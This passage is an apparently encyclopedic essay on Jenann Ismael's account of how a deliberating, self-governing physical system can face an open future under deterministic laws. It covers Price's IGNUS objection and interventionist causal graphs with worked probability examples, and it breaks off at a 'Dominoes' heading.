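# Self-governing physical systems and the open future in deterministic physics

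## Determinism and the question whether the future is open

Determinism is the thesis that the laws of nature, together with the complete state of the universe at one time, fix its state at every other time. It worries people mostly because the state of the universe includes human actions. If the laws and the state of the universe in 1900 already fix what a diner will order tonight, it is hard to see what is left for the diner to settle. Jenann Ismael, a philosopher of physics at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the choice itself is still the diner's to settle. In her view, the future is open to whoever has to act in it, even if the laws are deterministic.

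### What determinism is

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, by the philosopher of science Carl Hoefer, explains "fix" as logical entailment, in a sense broad enough to include mathematical consequence. If determinism holds, a true and complete description of the world at one moment, together with the true laws, is consistent with only one description of the world at any other moment.

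A billiard table can serve as a model of the universe. Suppose it is two metres long, with no friction, no pockets and perfectly springy cushions, and that a single ball travels straight up and down its length. At the start the ball is half a metre from the left cushion and moves right at one metre per second. This position and velocity are the ball's complete state, and we can calculate its later motion from them. The ball reaches the right cushion after 1.5 seconds and turns round. After 3 seconds it is again half a metre from the left cushion, now moving left.

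The arithmetic also works backward in time. Someone who knows only the state at 3 seconds can infer that the ball bounced off the right cushion 1.5 seconds earlier, and that it started in the same place but moving right. Position alone would not be enough, since the two states differ only in velocity. On a real table friction would stop the ball, and nobody could work out where it had come from by looking at the resting ball alone. The missing information would have passed into tiny motions of the cloth and the air, which is one reason determinism concerns the state of everything.

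Ismael (2007) points out in *Freedom, Compulsion, and Causation* that Newton's laws allow one to infer earlier states from later ones as surely as later states from earlier ones. The equations don't identify either state as producing the other. People tend to add that idea themselves, by taking determinism to mean that the past pushes the present along.

Determinism is defined in terms of the whole universe because a description of any smaller part can leave out something that affects what happens there. In Hoefer's example, Mary notices a bright blue star and decides to stay outside a little longer. The star's light entered the solar system only a day or so earlier, so a complete description of the solar system a month ago would not have fixed what she did. For the same reason, determinism is a poor fit for everyday talk of one event causing another. If Ted gets up for a beer because the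 game is on and he is thirsty, those reasons do not guarantee that he gets it, since the phone might ring. Under determinism, the state of the world in 1900 does entail that Ted gets his beer, but only by entailing everything else about that afternoon as well.

Determinism is easy to confuse with fatalism and with predictability. Fatalism is the belief that certain things will happen whatever anyone does. Determinism does not imply this, because if the ball is sent off in a different direction, it ends up somewhere else. Nor does determinism guarantee predictability. If a round obstacle is put in the middle of the table, each collision with it magnifies small differences in the ball's path, until two shots that began almost identically follow completely different paths. The table is still deterministic, but nobody with ordinary measuring instruments could say where the ball will be in an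 hour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that, for finite beings inside the world, predictability and determinism "are simply not logically connected at all".

### Laplace's intelligence and the four-dimensional universe

The most famous image of determinism combines it with predictability. In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knows every force in nature and the position of every thing at one instant, and that is powerful enough to analyse it all. Laplace wrote that "nothing would be uncertain" to such an intelligence, which would see the future as plainly as the past. Philosophers call it a Laplacean intelligence, or Laplace's demon. Few of them believe that it exists, but the worry about freedom does not depend on its existence. Hoefer compares that worry to the thought of being a marionette, and strings control a marionette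 whether or not anyone can predict its movements.

Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, finds Laplace more careful than many who quote the passage, since he requires the intelligence to know *all* the items of which nature consists, not just a great many of them. But she also notes that in the sentence just before, Laplace calls the present state of the universe the effect of its past and the cause of its future. This again adds the idea that earlier states push later ones into being, which is not in the equations.

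Relativity can make an open future look even less plausible. Ismael writes in *The Open Universe* that before the twentieth century, people usually imagined the universe as a large thing spread out in space and unfolding in time, with its past fixed and its future still to come. Relativity replaced this picture with a single four-dimensional whole made up of events, with three dimensions of space and one of time. No universe-wide "now" moves through it. The extinction of the dinosaurs, tonight's dinner and the death of the sun each have a place in the whole, and none is more real than the others. Philosophers often call this the block universe.

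The block universe and determinism are separate ideas. Determinism is the claim that, given the laws, one complete slice of the block fixes all the rest. A block universe could instead contain chance events that no other slice fixes. Ismael accepts the four-dimensional block as what physics teaches and grants determinism for the sake of argument, so she has to explain how the future can be open if both are true.

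### Three things an open future might mean

Ismael observes that people think of a landscape as a finished object that comes into view in stages, but think of next year as coming into being when it arrives. Fundamental physics does not support this view of the future, since its laws give the past no special status and do not pick out a present. Whether the common-sense view is mistaken, though, depends on what people mean by it. Someone who calls the future open may mean that nobody knows it, that nothing yet determines it, or that it depends on what they do.

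An open future is different from an unknown one, although the future is mostly unknown to us whether or not determinism is true. Ismael (2024), in *Author Response to Commentaries*, contrasts two people who keep changing their minds. A detective suspects a robbery gone wrong, then the husband, then the butler. A patient wavers between a lifetime of medicine and a risky operation that might be a cure. Both are uncertain, but the detective's changes of mind don't affect who committed the crime, and nobody would say that the culprit's identity was still open. What happens to the patient does depend on the patient's deliberation. Openness doesn't require ignorance either. Ismael's husband can predict what she will order in a restaurant, and she does not take this to mean that she has no choice. The physicist Roger Penrose made a similar objection in 1979, in a passage that Ismael quotes. He wanted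 to explain "the feeling that the past is unchangeable", and he thought our better knowledge of the past did not explain it.

If an open future is one that nothing yet determines, then determinism seems to rule it out. In a Newtonian universe, the laws and the complete state of the world this morning entail exactly one state this evening. Ismael argues from relativity that the matter is less simple, because the events in an agent's own past never suffice to determine its future. In "The Open Universe" she uses this argument to preempt an objection and rests her main case on other grounds.

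Ismael bases the openness of the future on the fact that parts of it depend on what people do now, while the past does not. In *The practical arrow*, Huw Price, a philosopher on whose work Ismael draws heavily, takes her to trace the fixed past and the open future to "the sense that we can affect the future but not the past". Openness in this sense comes in degrees. A decision to raise one's arm nearly always settles whether the arm goes up. A decision to exercise more this month settles less, and no decision affects the next eclipse. The future is open to a person where that person's choices make a difference, a region that is small by the standards of cosmology but includes most of what people care about.

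Dependence on action is compatible with determinism. The diner's meal depends on the diner's choice even if the state of the world in 1900 entails that choice. An opponent will ask why this dependence should be a comfort if the choice was entailed all along. Most of the dispute over Ismael's work is about whether she has a good answer.

Ismael's answer starts from the agent's place in the world. Laplace's intelligence is usually pictured as looking at the universe from outside, whereas a person is an embedded agent, meaning one that is part of the world it represents and acts in. She illustrates the difference with chess. Both players see the whole board, so neither has information that the other lacks. But the two players and a spectator differ in how their thinking affects the game. Black treats White's next move as something to predict from evidence and Black's own as something to decide,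 while White does the reverse. The spectator can treat both as things to predict.

### Why Ismael works with classical physics

On the usual account of quantum mechanics, a complete description of a radium atom gives only the probability that the atom will decay within a given time. If that account is right, determinism may no longer threaten the idea that the future is open.

One reply is that randomness would not help. Ismael argues in a footnote in *Causation, Free Will, and Naturalism* that people want their own wills to originate their actions, and that "random, spontaneous acts of nature" serve that purpose no better than the initial state of the universe. If a diner's order depended on the decay of an atom, the diner would, if anything, have less control over it.

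It is also unsettled whether quantum mechanics is indeterministic. Its central law, the Schrödinger equation, is deterministic. Chance enters only if one adds that a system stops following the equation when it is measured and instead "collapses" to one of several outcomes. Many-worlds interpretations leave out the collapse and remain deterministic. The theory that the physicist David Bohm proposed in 1952 is also deterministic. In it, particles have definite positions at all times, and a second equation guides their motion. Given a suitable statistical spread of starting conditions, its predictions agree with those of the standard theory. Nobody has yet extended it to the quantum field theories of modern particle physics, which is a serious weakness, but it does show that the experiments behind ordinary quantum mechanics cannot rule out determinism.

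Even classical physics has cases where determinism seems to fail. Hoefer's entry describes one devised by the philosopher John Norton, in which a ball rests on top of a dome. Newton's laws allow the ball to stay there forever or to start sliding at any moment in any direction. Some philosophers doubt that the dome counts as a proper Newtonian system. In this debate, "classical physics" therefore means the cases where determinism holds, which are the hardest test for Ismael's account. In the *Interview by Andres Lomena Cantos About How Physics Makes Us Free*, she calls it an open question whether physics is deterministic, and explains that she stays mostly within a deterministic setting because people usually see the threat to freedom there. Hoefer, who reviewed her book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, thinks the account also works in a world with some fundamental randomness. That seems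 right, since it doesn't require deterministic laws.

### The thesis and the works that carry it

Ismael argues that a person's deliberation is one of the physical processes by which the past leads to the future. If determinism is true, the past fixes what the person will do, but it does so through the person's decision. A person who learns of a prediction of that decision can take it into account and act against it. So someone who is still deciding has no settled fact about the choice to consult, and the future is for her, in Ismael's phrase, "no more stable than my decisions about what to do". This breaks no physical law, and an onlooker who doesn't share a prediction with her may well predict the choice correctly. Ismael insists that this openness is not only a matter of how things seem, because thoughts move bodies and bodies build bridges, so the world isn't complete without the thinking.

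She developed this position over some eighteen years. The 2007 paper, in the journal *Psyche*, discusses the idea that causes compel, and already treats decisions as acts that make themselves true. "Decision and the Open Future" followed in 2012. According to a summary in *Determinism, Free Will*, a list of papers on Ismael's website, it is about whether the familiar image of an open future "can be given literal content". "Causation, Free Will, and Naturalism" (2013) uses an account of causes from philosophy and computer science, which the 2007 paper had also used, and argues that this account removes the threat from earlier causes. The book *How Physics Makes Us Free* (2016) combines these ideas with a theory of the self. It also responds to the Consequence Argument, according to which nobody controls the past or the laws, and so nobody controls the actions they entail.

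The book also has a chapter on devices that do the opposite of whatever anyone tells them they will do. Ismael told Lomeña Cantos that she "didn't fully get to the bottom of" that puzzle, and the 2019 paper in *The Monist* is her second attempt at it.

"The Open Universe" adds the physics of time and uses it to explain why only the future is open. It appeared as a lead article in the Australasian Philosophical Review, which publishes such articles together with replies by other scholars. The journal's *Call for Proposals for Open Peer Commentaries* (2023) went out in May of that year. The issue is dated 2024 and includes eight commentaries, and Ismael's response to them came out online on 28 August 2025. The physicist Carlo Rovelli was the most enthusiastic commentator. In *Comment on Jenann Ismael's "The Open Universe"*, he concedes that he has often relied on two popular explanations of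 the open future that Ismael finds relevant but insufficient. Others were less convinced, including Zijian Zhu, who objected that Ismael slides from the instability of an agent's beliefs about the future to an instability in the future itself. Ismael denied this, answering that an agent's beliefs about what it will do are already part of what happens.

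## What makes a physical system self-governing

If a person's beliefs about what she will do help determine what happens, something in her has to turn those beliefs into movement. Most physical systems have no such part. Ismael (2010), in *Self-Organization and Self-Governance*, argues that the systems that have one form a real class, which she calls self-governing. A self-governing system is a complex system in which one subsystem gathers information, decides what to do and guides the behaviour of the whole.

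### From a rock to a planner

In "The Open Universe", Ismael begins with a rock rolling down a hill. The rock acts in a very weak sense, because the rolling is an event and the rock does it. A snowflake melting in the sun acts in the same sense, but neither has anything inside it that controls what it does.

A thermostat is a small step up. As the room cools, a metal strip bends and closes a switch that turns on the heating. The bend varies with the room's temperature and also controls what the device does. Ants do much more on similar principles. An ant that finds sugar leaves a scent trail on the way home, and other ants that meet the trail follow it. No ant needs to know where the sugar is or when another ant laid the trail.

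A creature that remembers many past events in the order they happened can find regularities in them, for instance that clouds of a certain kind come before rain. It can use these regularities to work out what would happen if it left now or waited, and then do whichever has the better result. Ismael calls this intelligent agency, "acting with foresight and letting the expected results guide your actions". She says little about the dogs and squirrels in the middle of the scale, because researchers know far more about how people handle information about time than about how other animals do.

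### Order with no part in charge

A system can behave in complicated, purposeful-looking ways without planning. A termite colony builds elaborate structures and stores food for the winter, but each termite responds in a fixed way to what is immediately around it, with no plan for the colony. This is self-organization, in which order arises from the parts without central control. A flock of birds turns together because each bird adjusts to its neighbours, and a snowflake grows its six arms as water molecules freeze onto it one by one.

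Slime moulds show in detail how this can work. They usually live as separate cells. When food runs short, the cells release a substance called cAMP, and any cell it reaches begins to produce more. The cAMP forms a spiral, and each cell moves to where the concentration is highest. The cells gather at the centre, where they build a stalk and a cap that scatters spores. The local concentration carries information about the whole group to each cell, but its effect on the cell is always the same. No central part collects the information and works out what the group should do.

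### A ship and its map

For contrast, Ismael describes a ship together with its crew and instruments. The crew members take readings and use them to plot the ship's position on a map. They compare the position with the destination, choose a course, and give orders to set the sails and rudder. The ship moves, so the next readings are different, partly because of the last orders. Ismael calls this cycle the self-representational loop.

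She stipulates that nobody on board, not even the captain, has a picture of the whole operation. Each crew member follows a simple script about one piece of equipment or one calculation. The ship's plan comes out of the work done on the map and was never in anyone's head beforehand.

If the cycles become shorter and shorter, the map and the ship end up changing each other continuously. With *x* for the state of the ship and *m* for the state of the map, the equations have this form:

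d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*, *m*)  and  d*m*/d*t* = *g*(*m*, *x*)

In general, neither equation can be solved alone, because each contains the other's variable. Ismael uses this coupling to distinguish self-governing systems from those governed by something else. The map and the ship have to be described together, unlike a clock and the clockmaker who builds it and walks away. Coupling isn't enough for self-governance, since two pendulums on the same wall shake each other and obey equations of this form, but neither governs anything. The map also stores information in a form that doesn't depend on where the ship is. The coastline stays fixed on the paper while the mark for the ship's position moves.

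This arrangement makes the ship's response function more flexible than the thermostat's. A response function, in Ismael's terms, is a rule that pairs each stimulus with a response. The thermostat's rule might be to heat below 19 degrees and stop above it. Its response *r* depends only on the stimulus *s*, so *r* = *R*(*s*). The ship's response also depends on the map *m* and the goal *g*, so *r* = *R*(*s*, *m*, *g*). A crew that sights a lighthouse on the left may turn towards it, turn away or hold course, depending on where the ship is and where it is going, so the rule that links sightings to turns can change within the hour.

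Conditioning can also change a response function, as when a rat learns to avoid a lever that shocks it. But this usually takes repeated pressure from outside, so it suits features of the world that change slowly. An animal's location changes too fast for this, and Ismael concludes that behaviour can keep up with location only if the animal explicitly represents where it is.

She also borrows an observation from Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, that an ant's path over rough ground is complicated because the ground is, while the ant's own rules are simple. She thinks people's behavior, by contrast, varies in more ways than the stimulus does. She admits in a footnote that this can't serve as a test for self-governance, since nobody has a neutral way to measure how complex a stimulus is.

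Self-governance is slow and resource-intensive, so it is useful only where flexibility matters. The roboticist Rodney Brooks built robots from collections of reflexes. They were very fast in a wide range of surroundings but could not carry out long, complex plans. Nearly every real self-governing system combines deliberation with automatic processes. In a human body, for example, the heart and the immune system run without deliberation.

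Daniel Dennett, Ismael's main opponent in the paper, doesn't accept this dividing line. He thinks describing something as having beliefs and goals is a useful way to predict it, whether it is a termite colony or a person, and he finds "no theoretically motivated threshold" at which the description becomes literal. Ismael answers that in a self-governing system the description fits a real process in which the system represents its goals and compares ways of reaching them. The difference also matters in practice, because a legislature can order Walmart's head office to stop selling bullets, but an ant colony has no head office. These differences are real, though they come in degrees, as her own mixed cases show. Dennett could keep his continuum and still accept most of what she says about its two ends, and Ismael says that in many ways she is not far from him.

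### The executive committee

In *How Physics Makes Us Free*, Ismael compares a person to a corporation run by an executive committee. As Hoefer explains in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the committee has better information than anyone else about the company and its surroundings, though it doesn't know everything. It judges what would be best all things considered, then sends its decisions to the departments that have to carry them out.

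In a person, information from the senses goes up, together with the demands of hunger, fear and other drives. *On Being Someone* (Ismael, 2014) treats drives as claims on behaviour that often conflict with one another and with longer plans. In deliberation, the person weighs these claims in the light of what they know, judges what is best for the whole, and sends commands down to the body. Someone who gets hungry halfway through a job interview stays in the chair, because the wish for the job outweighs the hunger. In a free market, by contrast, traders can each pursue their own gain without anyone calculating what would be good for the market as a whole.

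A self-governing system doesn't have to control everything it does from the center. Central control can extend to every detail or be reserved for big decisions. People type and drive largely by routine, but Ismael still counts these as things they do because, unlike digestion, they can be brought under deliberate control. She compares them to the CIA's covert operations, which are acts of the American government even when Congress never voted on them.

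Control can fail at each stage. Information may be wrong or may never reach the committee. Like a weak government, the committee may make decisions that have no effect, so that a person deliberates and then follows whichever appetite is strongest at the moment. The committee may be divided, and Ismael notes that people differ in how unified they are and change over a lifetime. People may also deliberate only after they have acted. She allows that human life may contain "less genuine self-government and more post-hoc rationalized self-organization" than people have thought. This is a serious concession, because a decision that only explains an action afterwards did not help determine it.

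In *Does physics make us free?*, the philosopher Natalja Deng and the mathematical physicist Klaas Landsman review the book. They find the comparison with a corporation interesting, but say that Ismael assumes it instead of arguing for it, and that the book doesn't discuss cognitive neuroscience. The first complaint is fair to the book, but less so to her work as a whole, since the 2010 paper argues for the distinction behind the comparison. The second is harder to answer, because even in that paper Ismael says only that the mind may be like a virtual machine running on the brain, and calls the relation between the two "ill-understood and hotly contested".

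In the master's thesis *Architects of Our Own Experience* (University of Waikato, 2024), Evans accepts the self-governing system and tries to fill the gap with a theory of the brain called predictive processing. It holds that the brain constantly predicts sensory input and reduces its errors either by revising the predictions or by acting to make them come true. This offers a possible mechanism for the committee's work, but it ties the account to one theory of the brain. Ismael needs only the weaker claim that deliberation happens early enough, and has enough influence, to change what the body does, though neuroscientists could still find that it rarely does.

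### Where the point of view comes from

Real committees are made up of people, who already have points of view. If the brain needed a little person inside it to read the reports, comparing it to a committee would explain nothing.

Ismael avoids this by treating a point of view as something the brain produces when it combines information. She describes detectives who interview several witnesses to a crime. One witness heard a bang and another saw a flash. The detectives put all the reports on a single timeline, fill in gaps and sort out contradictions, and end up with an account that no witness could have given. The brain does something similar with sight, hearing and touch. It places their information in a common space, so that a person can ask whether the thing she hears is the thing she sees. Unconscious processes do this, and no subject has to exist beforehand to supervise them. A subject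 exists once the sights and sounds all belong to a single view.

Judgements and decisions need a further step, which Ismael models on a jury. Jurors can disagree without any of them being inconsistent, but the jury as a whole can't find a defendant both guilty and not guilty on the same charge. The verdict belongs to the whole jury and doesn't exist until the jury gives it. She thinks that someone who says "I'll do it" is likewise making up their mind, not reporting on it.

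Ismael uses this to answer Descartes, who argued that the mind can't be material because it has no parts. A jury's verdict has no parts either, though the jury can have twelve members. The same idea explains why neuroscientists don't find a self among the neurons, just as visitors to a company's headquarters don't find the company as a separate thing inside the building.

Deng and Landsman object that a point of view normally belongs to someone distinct from it, so explaining how a point of view is constructed ("by whom?", they ask) doesn't explain how its occupant came to exist. Ismael had already answered this in a note two years before the book: "When you have the point of view, you get the occupant for free." She says that moving from "there is a point of view" to "there is someone whose point of view it is" changes the grammar but adds nothing to the world.

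This is persuasive about juries, because once we know how twelve people reached a verdict, there is no further question about who occupies the jury's standpoint. It is less persuasive about people, because a person has conscious experiences of seeing and hearing from their point of view, while the jury itself has no experiences.

Hoefer raises a related worry about the corporation. The executives are usually conscious during meetings, but the company isn't, and including their consciousness in the comparison would bring back the little people in the brain. So the role of conscious experience in self-governance remains unclear, which Ismael acknowledges, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. In her 2025 reply to the commentaries, she sets the problem aside by using robots and computers as her examples. Hoefer doesn't think this gap undermines her account. That seems right if the question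 is whether deliberation controls the body, but readers who think a choice is theirs only if they make it consciously will want her to say more about the role of consciousness.

### The observer who never acts

Self-reference plays a large part in "The Open Universe". Anything that tries to describe the whole universe from inside it must also describe itself, including its own act of describing. At some points Ismael seems to suggest that self-reference is what turns an observer into an agent, but Price constructs an example to show that it isn't.

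Price starts with the angels in Wim Wenders's film *Wings of Desire*, who watch over Berlin unseen. In his version they have no wishes about what happens, and only record and predict it. Each angel then sits on one Berliner's shoulder and tries to predict what that person will do. Next, Price supposes that the predictions disturb the Berliners in ways the angels can't foresee, so some predictions make themselves false. This is a case of what Ismael calls interference, where the fact represented can't be settled independently of representing it. Even then, the angels are only trying to find out what will happen.

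Finally, Price imagines a mind that relates to its own body as an angel relates to its Berliner. It gathers information about itself and predicts its own movements, and its predictions may affect them, but it never chooses a movement to bring about a result. He calls it an IGNUS, an "information gathering but not utilising system". The name plays on IGUS, the physicist Jim Hartle's term for a system that does use its information. Price remarks that people who have been severely depressed may have some idea of what being an IGNUS is like.

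The example rests on a distinction between enquiry and decision. In enquiry people try to make their beliefs fit the world, and in decision they try to make the world fit what they have decided. An enquiry about oneself is still an enquiry. As Price puts it, "A spectator doesn't become a player simply by wandering onto the field". He says he is only making explicit something Ismael takes for granted, and his real disagreement with Ismael is about why nobody can affect the past.

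Ismael replies that it depends on what one means by an agent. In the thin sense, everything that exists is an agent, even a speck of dust, because some of what happens is what it does. In the thick sense, an agent deliberates about what to do. She agrees with Price that an observer who represents itself need not be an agent in the thick sense. She prefers to build up from thin agency so that no single step looks mysterious. To be capable of deliberation, a system must act in ways that affect the world around it, and it must be organised to exploit those effects for its own ends. On this account, deliberation is the strategic use of interference. Even a person who meets these conditions can choose not to intervene, as meditation students do when they follow their teachers' advice to watch thoughts pass without trying to control them.

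On this point Ismael concedes nearly everything Price asked for. She says that deliberation takes "a good deal more than simply self-reference". She keeps her order of explanation and still calls a rock an agent, though she regards the second as partly a matter of terminology.

Her reply is less accurate about the angels. She says the example leaves out any connection between their actions and the wider world, but Price had given them one, since their predictions disturb the Berliners. The IGNUS has no use for that connection. It has no goals, and it does not compare possible actions and act on the result, so it lacks the subsystem that makes a system self-governing.

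The concession also means that Ismael cannot base her claim about the open future on thin agency, since a rock is an agent in the thin sense and nobody thinks the future is open to a rock. Her claim has to rest on thick agency, and therefore on deliberation being one of the causes of what the body does.

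## Decisions as causes in the interventionist account

Deliberation can be one of the causes of what the body does only if causes exist. In 1913 the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that a mature science has no use for them. He called the law of causality "a relic of a bygone age" that survives, like the monarchy, because people wrongly think it harmless. If Russell was right, decisions cause nothing, and neither do past states of the world, such as its state in 1900.

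Ismael wants to keep the idea of causation while denying that causes could force a decision on anyone. She relies on the interventionist account, in which a causal claim is about what would change if someone altered one thing from outside.

### Why physics seems to have no causes

Newton's laws work equally well forward and backward in time, but people think of a cause as something that comes before its effect and brings it about. The laws also relate only states of the whole world, while people think of causes as local events, such as striking a match or turning a car key.

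Russell's remedy was to replace causes with laws. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright replied in 1979 that people who want to achieve something can't do without causes. In her example, as Ismael retells it, smoking causes both bad breath and cancer, so the two tend to go together. Someone who knew only this correlation might try to prevent cancer with mints.

An invented example shows the mistake. Suppose that 500 people out of 1,000 smoke, and that 10 per cent of the smokers and 1 per cent of the others get cancer. Suppose too that 80 per cent of the smokers and 20 per cent of the others have bad breath, which has no effect on cancer. Then 500 people have bad breath and 500 don't, and cancer occurs in 41 of the first group and 14 of the second. But if all 1,000 people took mints, there would still be 55 cases, whereas there would be only 10 if none of them had ever smoked.

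No one can tell from the correlation alone which of these two policies would work. Ismael thinks the same is true of dynamical laws in general. For almost any set of equations with two or more variables, several causal accounts fit the equations equally well but differ on what would happen if someone changed one of the variables.

### Setting a variable from outside

The interventionist account grew out of work by Clark Glymour's group at Carnegie Mellon University and, independently, by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose book *Causality* appeared in 2000. James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) made it better known among philosophers. An intervention sets one variable independently of its usual causes to see what else changes. For example, handing out mints is an intervention on breath because it sets how people's breath smells whether or not they smoke.

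A causal graph represents each variable as a point and has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. The graph for this example has an arrow from smoking to bad breath and another from smoking to cancer, but none between bad breath and cancer. To intervene on breath, one erases the arrow that leads into it and leaves the rest of the graph alone. Pearl writes "do" for an intervention, which gives two different probabilities:

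P(cancer | bad breath) = 41/500 = 0.082

P(cancer | do(bad breath)) = 55/1,000 = 0.055

The upper figure is the cancer rate among people who happen to have bad breath. The lower figure is what the rate would be if someone gave everybody bad breath, for instance with garlic. The rate would be the same if everybody took mints, so bad breath isn't a cause of cancer. For smoking, the two kinds of probability are equal, because nothing in this graph affects both smoking and cancer.

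Smoking also screens off bad breath from cancer. Once we know that someone smokes, learning about their breath gives no further information about their risk, which is 10 per cent either way. In general, *B* screens off *A* from *E* if

P(*E* | *A*, *B*) = P(*E* | *B*)

for all the values that *A* and *B* can take together.

Ismael also imagines a news programme on which a weatherman forecasts rain and President Obama then announces new measures in Afghanistan. The two statements may be equally reliable guides to what happens next, but firing the weatherman wouldn't keep the rain away, while removing Obama would stop the measures. A decision is connected to the action that follows it in the same way as Obama's announcement is to the measures.

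### Deciding to get up at six

"The Open Universe" contains a small causal graph of a person trying to predict her own action. Ismael uses *B* for the decision and *E* for the action. *A* stands for all the facts about the person's history that influence the action through the decision, so arrows run from *A* to *B* and from *B* to *E*. *C* and *D* are other influences, such as mood, hunger, unconscious bias or a weak will, and their arrows go directly to *E*.

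Ismael gives no numbers, but it is easy to add some. Let *B* be a decision in the evening to get up at six the next morning, and let *E* be getting up at six. Suppose that someone who has decided to do it succeeds with probability 0.8, and that someone who hasn't gets up at six anyway with probability 0.05. A person who has worked early shifts for years makes the decision with probability 0.9, and a person who has worked nights makes it with probability 0.3. If we know only their histories, we calculate the chance that each gets up at six as follows:

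P(*E*) = P(*E* | *B*) P(*B*) + P(*E* | not-*B*) P(not-*B*)

Early shifts: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.725

Night work: 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.275

Once we know what each of them has decided, their histories make no difference to the probability that each gets up at six. It is 0.8 for both if they have decided to, and 0.05 if neither has.

This only works if *C* and *D* don't depend on *A*. Suppose that people who have decided to get up at six do so with probability 0.9 when they are rested and 0.5 when they are tired. If each person is tired one night in four, their average chance is the 0.8 used above. But suppose that the early-shift worker is tired one night in ten and the night worker six nights in ten. Then their chances after making the same decision are 0.86 and 0.66, because their histories now affect the outcome partly through tiredness rather than entirely through the decision.

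Tiredness mustn't affect the decision either. If it did, a night worker who decided to get up at six would probably be unusually well rested. The worker's history would then help us predict the action even after we knew the decision.

Ismael avoids the first problem by defining *A* to include only the part of a person's history that acts through the decision. This makes it much less surprising that the decision screens off *A*. The interesting question is how much of a person's history belongs in *A* and how much in *C* and *D*. Ismael accepts that the answer varies, since some people decide to give up gambling but never do.

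Where nearly everything runs through *A*, the decision is a causal bottleneck, an event through which every relevant causal route from past to outcome passes. Ismael writes in "The Open Universe" that any prediction of the action "has to pass through your decision", though she does not use the word "bottleneck" there. In her 2016 book she uses the term "pivotal control". According to a passage that the philosopher Tuomas Pernu (2017) quotes in *Can Physics Make Us Free?*, a person has this control over a kind of behaviour when "decision plays a pivotal role in its production". Almost every causal route to a sneeze bypasses decision, so there is no bottleneck and the person has very little control.

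If *A*, *C* and *D* are independent of one another, the whole graph corresponds to one formula:

P(*A*, *B*, *C*, *D*, *E*) = P(*A*) P(*C*) P(*D*) P(*B* | *A*) P(*E* | *B*, *C*, *D*)

To intervene on the decision, one deletes the factor P(*B* | *A*), sets *B* to the chosen value and leaves everything else unchanged. The action then depends on the new value of *B*, but the history doesn't. Suppose the two work histories are equally common and we learn that a stranger has decided to get up at six. The probability that the stranger has worked early shifts is then 75 per cent. If a coin toss had determined the decision, the probability would have stayed at 50 per cent.

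Price finds the same contrast in a 1929 paper by the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey. Ramsey thought that a person's present choice can be a sign of the past to other people, but that for the person choosing, it affects only the probability of the future. In Price's example, a Berliner's choice of a particular doughnut may be a sign that she grew up in the city, but she can't choose the doughnut in order to have grown up there. Ismael agrees that people have to treat their own actions as interventions, and says this is because a decision makes itself true.

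Still, as Ismael points out, no decision is cut off from its causes. The night worker's decision has a history, whether or not anyone includes it in a graph. So Ismael needs to explain why this history doesn't turn the decision into something that merely happens to the worker.

### Why causes do not compel

Ismael's 2007 paper is about where the idea of compulsion comes from. People first learn about causes by pushing, holding, kicking and yanking things. When they throw a ball, they feel force pass from the hand to the ball. They then carry this feeling over to determinism. In a conversation with the physicist Sean Carroll, *Jenann Ismael on Connecting Physics to the World of Experience*, she describes people as imagining "a sort of causal force" that comes from the initial conditions of the universe.

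David Hume argued that people get the idea of compulsion from their own experience and wrongly project it onto regularities in the world. Ismael defends a version of this view and adds an account of how the experience arises. She imagines a parent in a video arcade, watching a child play, with one hand resting on the controls of another machine. The parent notices that these idle hand movements are changing things on the screen. By experimenting with the knobs and pedals, the parent learns what each of them does and begins to feel present in the game. Ismael thinks that people get their sense of making things happen in the same way, by repeatedly acting and watching the result. Eventually it seems to them that the arm *has* to move when they will it. She concludes that this feeling of necessity connects ideas in the mind and not events in the world.

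The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show that compulsion is unreal. People also got their first idea of heat from a sensation, and heat is real. A better reason to give up the idea of compulsion is that nothing in the laws corresponds to it and causal claims make sense without it. If "smoking causes cancer" means that fewer people would get cancer if fewer people smoked, it can be true without any force compelling smokers to get the disease.

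In her 2013 paper, Ismael adds an argument about models, using the example of Joe, who wants to become a mechanic. If the engine he is studying were sealed off from the rest of the world, and he had a law for calculating its complete state at any time, he could predict everything the engine would do. But he still wouldn't know what would happen if he took out a valve and pressed on it harder than the camshaft ever does. To learn that, he has to study the parts separately. In the assembled engine, the camshaft always controls the valve, so a description of the whole engine leaves out how the valve would respond to anything else.

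Ismael calls a model of the valve narrow in scope and a model of the whole engine wide. The force on the valve is a free variable in the narrow model, but its value depends on the camshaft in the wide model. Joe needs both models, and neither shows that the other is wrong.

Ismael thinks the same is true of decisions. Someone wondering whether to get up at six treats the decision as a free variable and asks what would follow from each option. A psychologist may use a wider model, in which the decision depends on upbringing or culture. The widest model would cover the entire universe and make every decision depend on the universe's initial state. In her view, the wide and narrow models conflict no more than distant and close views of a building do, though people often assume that the wide model exposes the narrow one as an illusion. Which model to use depends on what one wants to do, and a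 person who has to choose needs the narrow one.

A model of the entire universe can't include interventions, because interventions come from outside a system and nothing is outside the universe. Pearl accepts that in such a model "causality disappears because interventions disappear". Pernu writes that the initial conditions and the laws are "grounds for everything, but causes for nothing". So on the interventionist account, the complete initial state of the universe doesn't cause a decision, though together with the laws it still entails the decision.

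This is a good answer to anyone who fears that the Big Bang controls what they do, but it is less comforting about causes closer to the decision. Suppose we move the night worker to early shifts for several years, and the probability of deciding to get up at six rises from 0.3 to 0.9. The work history is then a cause of the decision, by the same test that makes the decision a cause of the action. Pernu makes this objection in general terms. Ismael may have shown that decisions make a difference to actions, but few of her opponents denied that. They want to know whether earlier events make the same kind of difference to decisions, and Pernu finds no argument that they don't.

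Ismael says that models of how culture and early experience shape people's choices can help people understand themselves. The best reply on her behalf is that years of early shifts change the worker's judgement without overriding it. They change what the worker is used to and cares about, and the worker then decides on that basis. Such influence isn't compulsion, but it still leaves the worker without what the philosopher Galen Strawson calls "ultimate, buck-stopping responsibility".

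Ismael allows that people may want responsibility of this kind. She responds that science often overturns beliefs people held before studying a subject, as general relativity did with beliefs about space and time. The comparison is limited because physicists had evidence against the older ideas of space and time, but no experiment shows how much responsibility a person needs to deserve blame. In a footnote, Ismael says that the practice of holding people responsible needs a separate argument.

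### Dominoes

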